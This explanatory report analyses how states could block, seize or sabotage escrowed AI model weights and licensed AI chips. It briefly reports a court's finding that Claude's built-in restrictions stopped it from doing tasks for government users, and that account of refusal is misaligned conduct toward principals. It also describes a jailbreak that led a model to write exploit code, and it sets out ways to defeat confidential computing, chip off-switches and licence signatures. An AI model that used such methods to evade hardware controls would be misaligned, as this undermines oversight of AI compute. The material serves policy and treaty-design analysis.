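Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He also said Anthropic would keep serving his department for up to six months while it switched to another supplier. The formal designation followed in early March.

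Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims in the California case. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the procurement law. The government had also backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered.

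On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the other statute. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a recent disagreement had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform in an overseas operation. It also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its political views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

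ABC News reported that Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

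An escrow's release date could easily pass before a court rules. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, because it was reluctant to manage the department's choice of AI suppliers during an active military conflict. It ruled on the merits more than six months after the designation. B would also need A's developer to be willing to sue its own government.

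Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost government business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the military's systems. Anthropic also cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to supply a complete replacement. Once B holds readable weights and can run them on chips that need no further permission, an order to A's developer comes too late to stop B from using the model. Access through the developer's own servers is much easier to stop.

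### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June requiring it to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

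The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic understood that it involved a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could do the same. Anthropic complied but objected that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

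Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos for a set of American organisations, but Fable remained off. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the number approved at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June and that Anthropic restored general access on 1 July. When the controls ended, the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos to its remaining partners, including the foreign ones.

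By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models, rapid warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a large allocation of compute for testing and research. According to Bove, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

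*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. A similar order from A could block a release to B without mentioning the treaty. It could bar the developer from giving the model to any foreign national, including B's officials and most of the staff of C's custodian. It could also remove the developer's foreign employees from the project, including any who might otherwise warn B.

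American customers also lost access to the models as soon as the June directive took effect, which may have added to the pressure to settle, although neither side has said so. An order that stopped only a promised delivery to B would not take anything away from A's own public.

### Export rules as a barrier to release

If A's law requires a licence to export model weights, A can block a release without waiting for an emergency by leaving the application unanswered. In June the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI, and by October it had a framework that Conner describes as a de facto licensing system for models. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to its terms. A foreign beneficiary would find it hard to judge whether an escrowed American model could lawfully leave the country on the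 release date.

China also controls technology exports. In August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis, to its catalogue of restricted technologies, which companies need a government licence to export.

If the depositor were a Chinese developer, a rule of this kind might restrict the delivery of weights but not online access. That would push B towards online access, which a government can cut off within hours.

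A treaty could require A to grant the export licence on the day of the deposit instead of the day of release. B would then know early whether A meant to allow the export. To block the export later, A would have to revoke the licence openly instead of merely delaying it. But the licence would still depend on A's law, which A can change.

### Who can block a chip

Governments can also put pressure on hardware companies. In 2025, the Dutch and Chinese governments both did this to Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with its headquarters in the Netherlands. On 30 September, the Dutch economics minister used a Cold War law on the supply of essential goods to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. A few days later, China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. China eased the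 ban in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order soon afterwards.

Controlling Nexperia's head office therefore did not give the Dutch government control of the whole supply chain. A chipmaker in A may similarly depend on a foreign factory whose government can stop production. But Nexperia's products are mostly simple components that work without anyone's permission, so China's ban affected new deliveries and did not disable the parts already in cars. A government that controls the signing key for licensed AI chips can also disable chips that have already been delivered.

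The Chinese government raised a related fear about Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require makers to give export-controlled chips a way to verify their location. Location checks alone cannot turn a chip off, but operating licences can. Under an escrow, B would therefore have to accept a feature that China accused Nvidia of hiding.

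B's position is weak even though the chips are in its own building. Suppose it has 10,000 chips with three-month licences that expire on evenly spread dates. If A orders the chipmaker to stop signing new licences, about 110 chips will stop each day and all of them will be idle within three months, without A sending anyone to B. To undo this, B would have to free the chips itself, which would take 500 days if it learned to free twenty a day safely.

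B can also block chips, but only those in its own hall, by cutting their power. That would hurt A if A's companies were renting them. A has the advantage because the chips continue to need its signature.

### What limits these orders

A state that orders a company to alter a product depends on people who understand the product. Few engineers could plant a convincing flaw in a frontier model, and some of them might resign or talk to the press. The D.C. Circuit recorded that when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic. But signing a brief is much less risky than disobeying an order, and if the order is to withhold a product, there is very little that staff could refuse to do.

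Publicity is also a less reliable check on orders that affect escrowed models. Anthropic announced the June directive the day it arrived, partly because its customers had just lost access and needed an explanation. An escrowed model has no customers before its release date, so A could order a false deposit without anyone outside the developer noticing.

Dealing with several suppliers helps protect B only if they answer to different governments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A customer that had switched from Anthropic to another American company could therefore have met a similar barrier. Having rival suppliers can also make it easier for a government to put pressure on one of them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other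 vendors, and several had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Foreign signatures offer stronger protection, provided the chips require them from the start. The factory could fix three public keys in each chip, one each for A's chipmaker, an agency in B and an agency in C. Routine licences would need any two of the three signatures, so B and C could keep the chips running if A refused. B and C could also work together to unlock the chips early, so A would want C to be neutral.

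New firmware should need all three signatures, because otherwise two signers could change the rules without the third. The agencies in B and C would need to read the source code and compile it themselves, to confirm that the result exactly matches the file they are about to sign. They would also want to take apart a random sample of chips and look for hidden circuits. But requiring all three signatures lets A block any update, including an urgent repair. The chips must therefore be able to keep running on old firmware, or control over updates will give A back the veto it gave up on licences.

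The chipmaker could instead sign all the licences for the agreement's full term at the start and leave them with the neutral custodians. A later order to stop signing would then have no effect on the chips in B. But A would also be unable to cancel those licences if B broke the agreement.

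## Seizing the hardware and trying to open it

If State B cannot get enough key shares or a chipmaker's signature, it can send soldiers into the data centre on its own territory and try to open the equipment. What it gains depends on what is in the building and whether the machines are running when the soldiers arrive.

### What a seizure gives the state

In the running example, B already has an encrypted copy of the weights, 10,000 throttled chips and two of the seven key shares. Seizing the stored file gives B nothing new as long as the cipher holds. Under a 4-of-7 threshold, B can learn nothing about the key from two shares. B cannot guess the key either, because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, and a trillion machines each trying a trillion keys a second would need more than 10^45 years to test them all.

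Running machines are much more valuable. Suppose the treaty lets B use the model before the release date on sealed servers that never output the weights. Each server then contains the decryption key or the decrypted weights. B can keep the power on, cut the network connection and start trying to open the servers. If B cuts the power by mistake, the servers lose whatever was only in working memory and need the custodians' help to restart.

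A careful designer would make each server erase its key after several hours without contact from the custodians. B would then have hours for its attack instead of years, but a long network fault would also shut down a service that B was using lawfully.

The building will also contain spare devices. B can practise on these until it knows where the sensors are, without risking a device that holds anything valuable. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to look for flaws, then set up a process to repeat whatever works.

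### Why weights are more exposed in use

Computing directly on encrypted numbers is far too slow for a frontier model, so a machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run them. The weights are as safe as the cipher and the key while they are in storage, but once they are in use, their safety also depends on how well the machine prevents its owner from reading them.

Confidential computing tries to do this on commercial servers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works. The server's main processor sets up an isolated area and encrypts that area's memory with keys that the operating system cannot access. The hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips. An outside party checks signed reports from the processor and the AI chip, and the AI chip releases its session keys only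 if the check succeeds.

Published accounts disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips encrypt their own memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the older H100 left this memory unencrypted and Blackwell fixed this. *CloakLM* (2026) says both generations control which software can read the memory but leave the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every access would be too slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would take roughly 11% of its computing power, compared with 3% for encrypting the links between chips.

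A custodian would have trouble settling the question independently. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of the system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Attacks on confidential computing

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) defeated confidential computing on recent Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attack required physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and a state that had seized a data centre would have both. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes.

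The researchers extracted a key that an Intel machine uses to sign reports that it is protected, even though Intel's checks had confirmed the machine was fully up to date. With that key they could sign false reports for computers that had no protection. They also presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI workloads outside the protected area while the customer's checks still succeeded, without having to open an AI chip.

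B could use the same weakness without seizing anything. With one extracted key, it could pass off an unprotected server as a genuine device without a chipmaker's help. To prevent this, the custodians could accept only listed processors at sites they trust. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that such attacks are harder in a guarded data centre because someone has to install a device on the machine. The guards in B's data centre work for B, so they would not stop B from installing one.

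The manufacturers do not promise to stop these attacks. According to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), the attacks remain outside the scope of Intel's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel has also indicated that it cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so any affected machines already in B's hall would stay vulnerable.

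*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. The attack extracts the secret from which the processor derives the key it uses to sign its reports.

These results are a strong argument against using ordinary confidential computing to protect weights from the state that controls the building. They are weaker evidence about purpose-built enclosures, because the researchers attacked standard servers that had none.

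### How a sealed enclosure responds

A common design for a tamper-responsive enclosure embeds a fine conductive track in the walls, folded back and forth so that a drill or probe is likely to cut or disturb it. The electronics continually measure the track's electrical properties and treat a sudden change as an attack. Other sensors detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and rapid temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot disable the whole system by attacking a single point.

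The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. If it protects weights, it should erase the keys and any decrypted data before the attacker can reach them. That may not be enough to enforce a limit on computing power, because a chip can still be useful after its secrets are erased. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to ruin the chip permanently, for example with a surge of stored electricity or a thin layer of reactive material that burns the circuits. A party that wants to prevent any release could also trigger this mechanism deliberately.

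Sensors need electricity, so the enclosure must contain a battery or other reserve power for shipping and power cuts. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative in which the device calculates its key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure. If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, the measurements change and the device can no longer calculate the key. But this calculation may take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, so a running device still needs faster sensors.

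AI chips are harder to enclose than the small security modules for which engineers developed these methods. One Blackwell chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that cools it has to cross the security boundary. Hardware also breaks. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. Technicians normally open such machines to repair them, but a sealed unit might have to run with its faulty parts until someone replaces the whole unit.

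False alarms would add to the losses. For example, if each enclosure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each year, a cluster of 100,000 would lose about 100 devices a year. A designer could make the sensors less sensitive, but that would help an attacker who works slowly.

### What certification tests

The main standard for certifying security modules is the US government's FIPS 140, which has four levels. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, the highest, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM module.

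A laboratory certifies a module by testing it against the standard's list of requirements, whereas B could spend a year destroying a hundred copies to see whether the next one can survive. The certified devices are also small cryptographic modules. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that AI hardware would need an extended version of the standard, with requirements specific to high-performance chips and protection against leaks through signals such as power consumption.

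Petrie and Aarne conclude that nation-states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. The lack of a publicly known break is only weak evidence that states cannot do it, because few outsiders have the equipment to try and an intelligence agency that succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet. Manufacturers also keep their defences secret, so independent experts have little to examine.

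The unknown cost of opening each device matters much more for compute than for weights. If every opening costs $50 million, a state might pay for one copy of a frontier model but could never unlock a cluster that way. If openings after the first cost $5,000 each, opening 100,000 more devices would cost $500 million, and the enclosure would do little more than delay the state.

### One success or a hundred thousand

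B has to succeed only once to steal the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that B has 50 servers containing the model and a 5% chance of success on each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so B has about a 92% chance of getting the model.

Real attempts would not be independent. If B's method cannot work against this enclosure, all 50 attempts will fail for the same reason. But B's engineers may learn from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt should have a better chance than the first. The custodians can reduce the number of attempts B gets by keeping the key on fewer servers at any one time.

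To unlock compute, B has to succeed on many chips. Suppose that B wants 100,000 usable chips, and that each attempt to free one takes ten hours at a specialised workstation and succeeds 80% of the time. B has to attempt 125,000 chips, which takes 1.25 million workstation-hours. With 200 workstations running day and night, the job takes about 260 days and ruins 25,000 chips.

The answer changes greatly with the assumptions. All the inputs in this table are illustrative, and each attempt takes ten hours.

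| Usable chips wanted | Success rate | Workstations | Chips ruined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80% | 200 | 25,000 | 260 days |
| 100,000 | 20% | 200 | 400,000 | 1,042 days |
| 100,000 | 80% | 2,000 | 25,000 | 26 days |
| 10,000 | 80% | 200 | 2,500 | 26 days |

The last case would require 12,500 chips, more than B has in its hall. The delay is therefore most useful against a state that needs a very large cluster and has few specialised workstations. B also benefits before the end, since in the 260-day case it gains about 384 chips a day and has more than 11,000 after a month.

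Ansari argues that these attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a very capable state. That is probably true of methods that need a skilled operator and a scarce microscope for every chip. It is less certain if B can standardise the process, since the first successful attack may show how to do the next ones faster. O'Gara and colleagues also note that some machines used to image and modify chips are becoming cheaper.

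### Thousands of off-switches in each chip

A chip designer could force the attacker to repeat the work within each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a chip with thousands of security blocks. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as directing data left or right, and disables it when the block's allowance runs out. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a seized chip that loses power cannot keep running on its old allowance.

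To renew the allowance, a block generates a large random number and sends it out of the chip. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits. The block contains no secret for an attacker to extract. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

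The blocks are valuable because an attacker must disable them without damaging the functions they control. Suppose a physical attack safely bypasses a block 99.9% of the time, and the chip needs all 10,000 functions. If each attempt is independent, the chance of safely bypassing every block is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

A design mistake would undermine this calculation because every identical block would share it. The proposal therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some with different cryptography and some that compare stored random secrets instead of using cryptography. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against voltage attacks and leaking signals, and classifies hardware off-switches as needing further research and development.

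Random challenges would also remove one of B's protections against a chipmaker that refuses to cooperate. The chipmaker could not sign licences for the full term in advance, because it would not know which numbers the blocks would generate. A variant that uses a counter has predictable challenges, so it could accept licences signed in advance. Neither version protects weights, because the blocks control whether a chip works and do not hide the data inside it.

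### A flaw that works on every chip

The 260-day estimate assumes that B has to work on each chip separately. If B finds a flaw in the software that checks licences, it can write one program and run it on every chip of the same design. B might need a year to find the flaw but only an afternoon to use it. It would not have to open the expensive enclosures, so their sensors would detect nothing.

B might have helped to create the flaw. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state taking part in the design of treaty hardware could introduce a subtle weakness that it knows how to exploit, such as a vulnerability to a particular laser attack. Ansari considers states a more serious threat when they insert a backdoor during design or manufacturing than when they attack individual chips. An agency in B that reviews the firmware before signing it, as a safeguard against A, would also have an excellent opportunity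 to look for mistakes that it could keep to itself.

AI may make such flaws easier to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The model did the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

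After seizing a data centre, B could test every suspected flaw on its spare chips, with nobody to stop it. The larger uncertainty is whether skill at breaking mathematical designs carries over to the small, simple programs that check licences. A designer can make such a program short enough to prove mathematically that it follows its specification, but the proof would not cover physical interference or mistakes in the specification.

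Defenders can also use AI to search their own code for flaws, and they can start before anyone installs the chips. After installation, they are at a disadvantage. If A, B and C all have to sign new firmware, a repair has to wait until the slowest of them signs, and B can refuse to sign a repair that closes a hole it is using. AI therefore makes long testing before installation more important and the 260 days less dependable.

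### Copies that outlast the cipher

An intruder who copies the encrypted weights today can keep them until someone finds a weakness in the encryption. The custodians can later switch to a better cipher, but this protects only new copies, and B has had the old file since the day of the deposit.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found flaws in some widely used internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are newer methods intended to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to migrate their own systems several years from now, but moved the migration up to the first half of 2027.

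Their statement did not name the affected algorithms. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They did report the weaknesses to the US government, so if A is the United States, A may know whether an escrowed file is at risk while B and C do not.

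New discoveries in codebreaking would weaken some parts of an escrow more than others. Shamir's method for splitting the key does not rely on a hard mathematical problem, so no discovery can let someone recover the key from too few shares. The weights would normally be encrypted with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. A custodian that sends its share over a network usually relies on public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate secretly without first sharing a key. NIST's post-quantum standards replace older public-key methods, which suggests that the newly found weaknesses are in public-key encryption too, though the companies have not said so.

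If B recorded enough shares in transit, and they were encrypted with a weak public-key method, it could decrypt them and rebuild the key without breaking AES. The designers can prevent this by sending the shares on physical media. They could also encrypt each share with both an old and a new method, so that an attacker has to break both.

The new methods also carry risk, since HAWK too was meant to resist quantum computers. According to eSecurity Planet, the model that weakened HAWK also improved an attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Neither result affected systems in use, but a custodian choosing a cipher for a ten-year escrow would want a generous security margin.

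How much a late break matters depends on the purpose of the escrow. A commercial model that A promised B will probably be obsolete if B takes fifteen years to decrypt it, but a model that the parties locked away because it could help someone design a weapon may still be dangerous.

For compute, the danger is that B could forge the licensing authority's signature and issue its own licences to every chip at once. The main off-switch design uses elliptic-curve signatures, an older method that does not resist quantum computers, and builds the public key into the circuits, where nobody can replace it. If the blocks used several different signature methods, a discovery that broke one method would not unlock the whole chip.

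### Whether tamper evidence is enough

A hardware lock that can resist a determined state may be years away. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that, with substantial funding and cooperation from chipmakers, fully tamper-proof hardware could be in wide use between about 2032 and 2037. Retrofitted tamper-evident hardware, which inspectors would check periodically, could arrive between about 2029 and 2033. The article also reports that FlexHEG has stalled and has no active projects.

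Ansari would accept tamper evidence as the standard, and the practical case for this is good. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that physical inspections can often replace technical systems that do not yet exist. Inspectors could count the chips, check the seals and install cameras now. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some older seals have reportedly been defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without being detected.

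Detecting tampering protects compute better than it protects weights. Suppose inspectors check a random 300 of the 10,000 chips in B's hall, and the seals reliably show tampering. If B has opened 100 chips, the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If B has opened a single chip to extract a model, they have a 3% chance of finding it. Checking every chip would reveal the opened one, but B would already have the weights.

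Tamper evidence also stops helping once B has openly seized the hall. The strength of the hardware then determines how quickly B can use the chips. Whether that delay deters B depends on what the other states can do in the meantime.

For compute, tamper evidence is therefore a reasonable standard while inspections continue, provided that the other states could respond before B had unlocked a useful number of chips. For weights, it is safer not to run the model in B before the release date and to keep enough key shares outside B's reach. B could then attack only the encrypted file, but it would have to do without the model until the release date and trust the other custodians to deliver their shares then.

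## Destroying keys, disabling chips or withholding updates

A state can stop a release by destroying key shares, wrecking the sites that hold the encrypted file, or triggering the system's anti-theft defences. None of these requires it to read the weights or keep the chips working. It can also let the release go ahead but withhold updates, so that the recipients get an outdated model. In the running example, State A has the most reason to do this, because its developer keeps the original weights whatever happens to the escrowed copies.

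### Losing shares and copies one by one

Suppose the key needs four of the seven shares, and the losses come in this order.

| Event | Shares left | Encrypted copies left | Can the others open the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| A erases its three shares | 4 | 3 | Only if all of them take part |
| A deletes its copy of the file | 4 | 2 | Only if all of them take part |
| A fire destroys the copy in neutral State C | 4 | 1 | Only if all of them take part |
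| A break-in makes the international body's module erase its share | 3 | 1 | No |

State B ends up with a perfect copy of the file and two key shares but cannot use them. To stop the release permanently, A would have to destroy either all three copies of the file or its own three key shares plus just one share held abroad.

If A only refused to contribute its shares, B would also miss the release date, but a later government in A could change its mind, whereas nobody can recover an erased share. A's developer could still deposit the weights again, presumably on new terms, so after A destroys the key, B would have to negotiate again for what it had already been promised.

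A could also pass the loss off as an accident, because such accidents happen. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic body for cryptographers, had to annul an online election. Decryption required key parts from all three trustees, and one of them, Moti Yung, irretrievably lost his, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association arranged a new vote with a different trustee and a 2-of-3 threshold, as Turner reported for the technology site Digit. B, however, cannot repeat the deposit without A.

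### When the lock destroys its own key

Destroying the key in a tamper-responsive module is easier than stealing it, because a saboteur only has to set off one sensor, while a thief has to get past all of them. Setting off a sensor takes no expertise, and each one that designers add against thieves gives a saboteur another way to destroy the key.

Power cuts create the same conflict, because designers must decide what the module does when its backup battery is nearly empty. If it erases the key, anyone who can keep the power off long enough can destroy the share, but keeping the key leaves it unguarded.

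For chips, the danger is greater if the enclosure ruins the hardware as well as wiping it. Custodians could inspect a wiped chip and load new keys, but B would have to replace a ruined one. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and install, and mention whole racks and even whole data centres as possible boundaries. But larger enclosures would also reduce the number of alarms a saboteur had to set off. Disabling all of B's 10,000 chips would take 10,000 alarms if each chip had its own enclosure, but only 139 if each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips. In either case, an attacker who could trigger the alarms remotely through a software flaw might destroy the whole cluster.

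How much of this risk is acceptable depends on the purpose of the escrow. If two states have locked away a model because both consider it dangerous, they may prefer losing it to letting anyone steal it, so immediate erasure suits them. But if A has promised the model to B, permanent loss is the failure B wanted the escrow to prevent.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to an AWS facility in Bahrain to damage it. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli military campaign against it. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon, whose AWS is the largest cloud provider, for supporting the US military. The strikes damaged the buildings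 and disrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

AWS divides each region into availability zones so that customers can survive the failure of one. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the company's redundancy could withstand. AWS was still trying to restore the other two zones in the UAE, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

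Most customers had already recovered, either from backups or by copying still-accessible data to another region. An encrypted model file would also have survived if one copy had been on another continent, whereas three copies in three buildings in Bahrain might all have been lost.

Compute cannot be backed up. If a strike destroyed B's hall, B would need 10,000 new chips, and the company that makes them is in A. Moving the hall underground would help protect it, and the UAE is considering underground data centres, according to *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

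The Gulf attacks also weaken the case for relying on a neutral host. Iran treated Gulf states with American bases as targets, and said it hit these buildings because of their owner's ties to the US military. C could be neutral between A and B and still lose its copy and its share because an American cloud company ran the building. The attacker might have no interest in the escrow. If A and B were at war, A could describe a strike on B's cluster as an ordinary military operation.

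### What it costs to survive a loss

Storing more encrypted copies abroad is the cheapest protection, since each one needs only some disks and a locked room. But every copy gives another host state the chance to duplicate the file and wait for someone to break the cipher, and extra copies don't protect against the loss of the key.

Custodians can keep backups of their shares too, but a backup gives thieves a second place to steal the share from. Suppose that over the life of the escrow, each storage site has a 10% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of having it copied by a thief. If the risks at the two sites are independent, adding a second site cuts the chance of losing the share to 1% but raises the chance of theft to almost 10%. The location of the backup also changes who controls the key. If C stores its backup in B, B effectively has three shares. C could split the backup into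 pieces and spread them among several states, but recovery would then be slower and depend on more people.

Lowering the threshold from four to three would make it harder for A to block B's access, because after erasing its own shares A would have to destroy two of the remaining four instead of one. But B could then open the file early with the help of a single neutral custodian, so A would have to trust C and the international body more.

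Modules could also delay erasure so that custodians can check whether an alarm is real. But Petrie and Aarne write that some attacks call for a response within about a millisecond, so a module that waited an hour for instructions would give a skilled thief plenty of time. It is safer to have the module erase its share immediately and to let custodians replace it later. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate whenever the signal stops. Key modules could do the same. The custodians would then notice a missing share long before the release date and could issue a new set, provided at least four shares were left. This works when losses come months apart, but not if A destroys several sites in one night.

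### Puzzles that need no key-holder

These remedies all depend on people who keep shares of the key. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed a method that does not. The depositor hides the key behind a calculation that takes a chosen number of steps, and anyone who completes it gets the key.

The calculation is repeated squaring. The depositor multiplies two secret primes to get a modulus n. With the primes 11 and 23, n is 253. Starting from 2, the solver squares the number, keeps the remainder after dividing by 253, and squares that remainder in turn. Eight squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36 and 31. If the key is 100, the depositor adds 31 and publishes 131. A solver who reaches 31 subtracts it from 131 to find the key.

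The depositor has a shortcut because it knows the primes. Eight squarings raise 2 to the power 2^8, or 256. The depositor multiplies 11 − 1 by 23 − 1 to get 220, and Euler's theorem lets it replace the exponent 256 with its remainder after division by 220, which is 36. Raising 2 to the power 36 also gives 31. The saving is small here, but in a real puzzle the depositor needs only a few thousand multiplications, while the solver needs trillions.

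Extra computers hardly help the solver, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before. Rivest and his co-authors knew of no way to split the work to any large degree, though they did not prove that none exists. A solver who could factor n could use the depositor's shortcut, but with large enough primes, factoring takes far longer than the squaring unless the solver has a large quantum computer.

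In the example, A could not block a puzzle by withholding shares, because a puzzle has no shares. A would have to destroy every copy of the file and every computer working on the puzzle. B could run the calculation at several sites and save the latest number each day, so a raid on one site would delay it very little.

B would still have to start at once and keep going. If it began a ten-year puzzle five years late, it would finish about fifteen years after the deposit. Rivest and his colleagues thought the method might work best for puzzles that take less than a month. B also cannot tell whether a puzzle contains the right key by examining it, so the inspectors who test the model would have to oversee the puzzle's creation and the deletion of the primes.

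### How LCS35 fell fifteen years early

In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle, known as LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It was meant to take 35 years to solve and required about 80 trillion squarings. Rivest explained the forecast behind that number in a later talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second. Rivest assumed speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year afterwards, which implies about 195,000 a second by 2034.

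Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019, after three years and three months of computing. A second team finished on 10 May after two months (Rivest 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). Fabrot used the processor of an ordinary PC, while the second team used a faster squaring method on a programmable chip (MIT CSAIL, *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*). The running times imply that Fabrot's processor averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, four times the speed forecast for 2034, and the second team's chip about 15 million.

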